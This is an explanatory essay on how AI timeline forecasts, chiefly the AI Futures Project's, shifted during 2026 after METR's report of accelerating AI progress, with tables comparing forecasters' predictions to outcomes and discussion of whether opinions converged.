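The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot, in both directions. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) records that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. His median had moved to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out, and moved later still during 2025. That December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did.

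Sources differ even on the reason for that change. ＠IT's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), a Japanese report, attributed the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. The modellers, whose account is the better guide to their own model, attributed much of it to a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding.

Other forecasters were moving the same way. The risk expert Malcolm Murray said many had pushed their dates back as they saw how uneven AI's performance was, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian.

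Then the project's dates came forward again:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came partly from measurements. METR had a new set of tasks, recent models had kept to the faster trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The change also reflected his judgement of Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI Futures Project says impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, which is more than a third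 of the total change.

A reliable forecaster can also revise this often. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that if a rational forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all later changes should add up on average to p × (1 − p) by the time the question resolves. Starting from 50%, the total is 0.25, equivalent to 25 changes of ten percentage points or four changes of 25. Repeated changes in the same direction are a better sign of unreliability, as Barnett pointed out to Erdil, and the AI Futures Project does better than Erdil on that test.

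### Reactions to METR's November report

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed caused the largest forecast changes of 2026. Some of the people most worried about AI became far more alarmed. Cotra, who works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones. A critic of the intelligence explosion idea replied that the report "is missing too much".

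The finding shocked the AI Futures Project. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, its model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. A forecaster can respond by doubting either the model or the measurement. Suppose METR would produce an estimate this high 80% of the time if the true figure were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. Someone who fully trusted the 4% forecast would then raise the probability to only 25% and conclude that METR had probably overestimated. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that their model had been wrong. That is reasonable for people who know how roughly they chose its settings, but someone with more faith in the old model, or less in METR, could read the same report and change their forecast much less.

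Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes and argued that anyone making major ones was correcting an earlier mistake. The AI companies had been describing this acceleration for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, whereas Greenblatt had expected only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

The complaint is fair to people who ignored those statements, but less fair to people who discounted them because the companies have an interest in seeming close to powerful AI. Those people learned something new from METR, an outside group with access to the data, even though Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish.

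Sceptics could explain the speed-up without disputing METR's arithmetic. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites Imas and Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the speed-up, though they left open how much came from AI. Later in November, OpenAI published data showing that its models' progress had sped up only slightly on a measure similar to METR's, Mother Jones reports. That is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's doubling isn't yet typical of the industry, but OpenAI's staff also found AI very useful in their research.

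### Who had been too slow

Records of past forecasts could show whose readings of the evidence deserve more weight. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

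| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
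| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | Claimed in September 2026, not yet validated |

Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that people would have predicted well by assuming that what the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. So the leaders' incentives were a reason to adjust their forecasts, but ignoring those forecasts would have made most people's predictions worse.

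Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he placed them halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% represents the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

The rows of the table aren't independent tests, because they all reflect the same fast trend in AI. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A superforecaster could accept every missed benchmark forecast and still keep a median of 2047 for AGI, arguing that benchmark gains don't transfer to real work. The revenue row is harder to dismiss, because customers were paying for work.

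### Whether the spread narrowed

Within the AI Futures Project, shared evidence brought forecasts closer together, as Aumann's theorem would lead one to expect. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland were more than two years apart on when an automated coder would arrive. By November, both expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They use the same model and definitions and largely agree on what it would mean if Anthropic were moving faster, so the same report shifted Lifland's forecast more, since it had started further away.

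Patel and Christiano have since come close to that position. Both already thought that automated research would change everything once it arrived, and their only doubt was how soon that would be. Erdil has moved much less, and Naam took the autumn's data as a reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks.

The evidence from 2026 has therefore brought the forecasts of people who already interpreted it similarly closer together. It has probably also widened the gap between the AI Futures Project and the LEAP panel, whose members last gave their dates in April and May. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates earlier since then, so the gap has grown unless the panel's median has moved earlier by at least as many years. No one has yet published answers the panel gave to the same question after METR's report.
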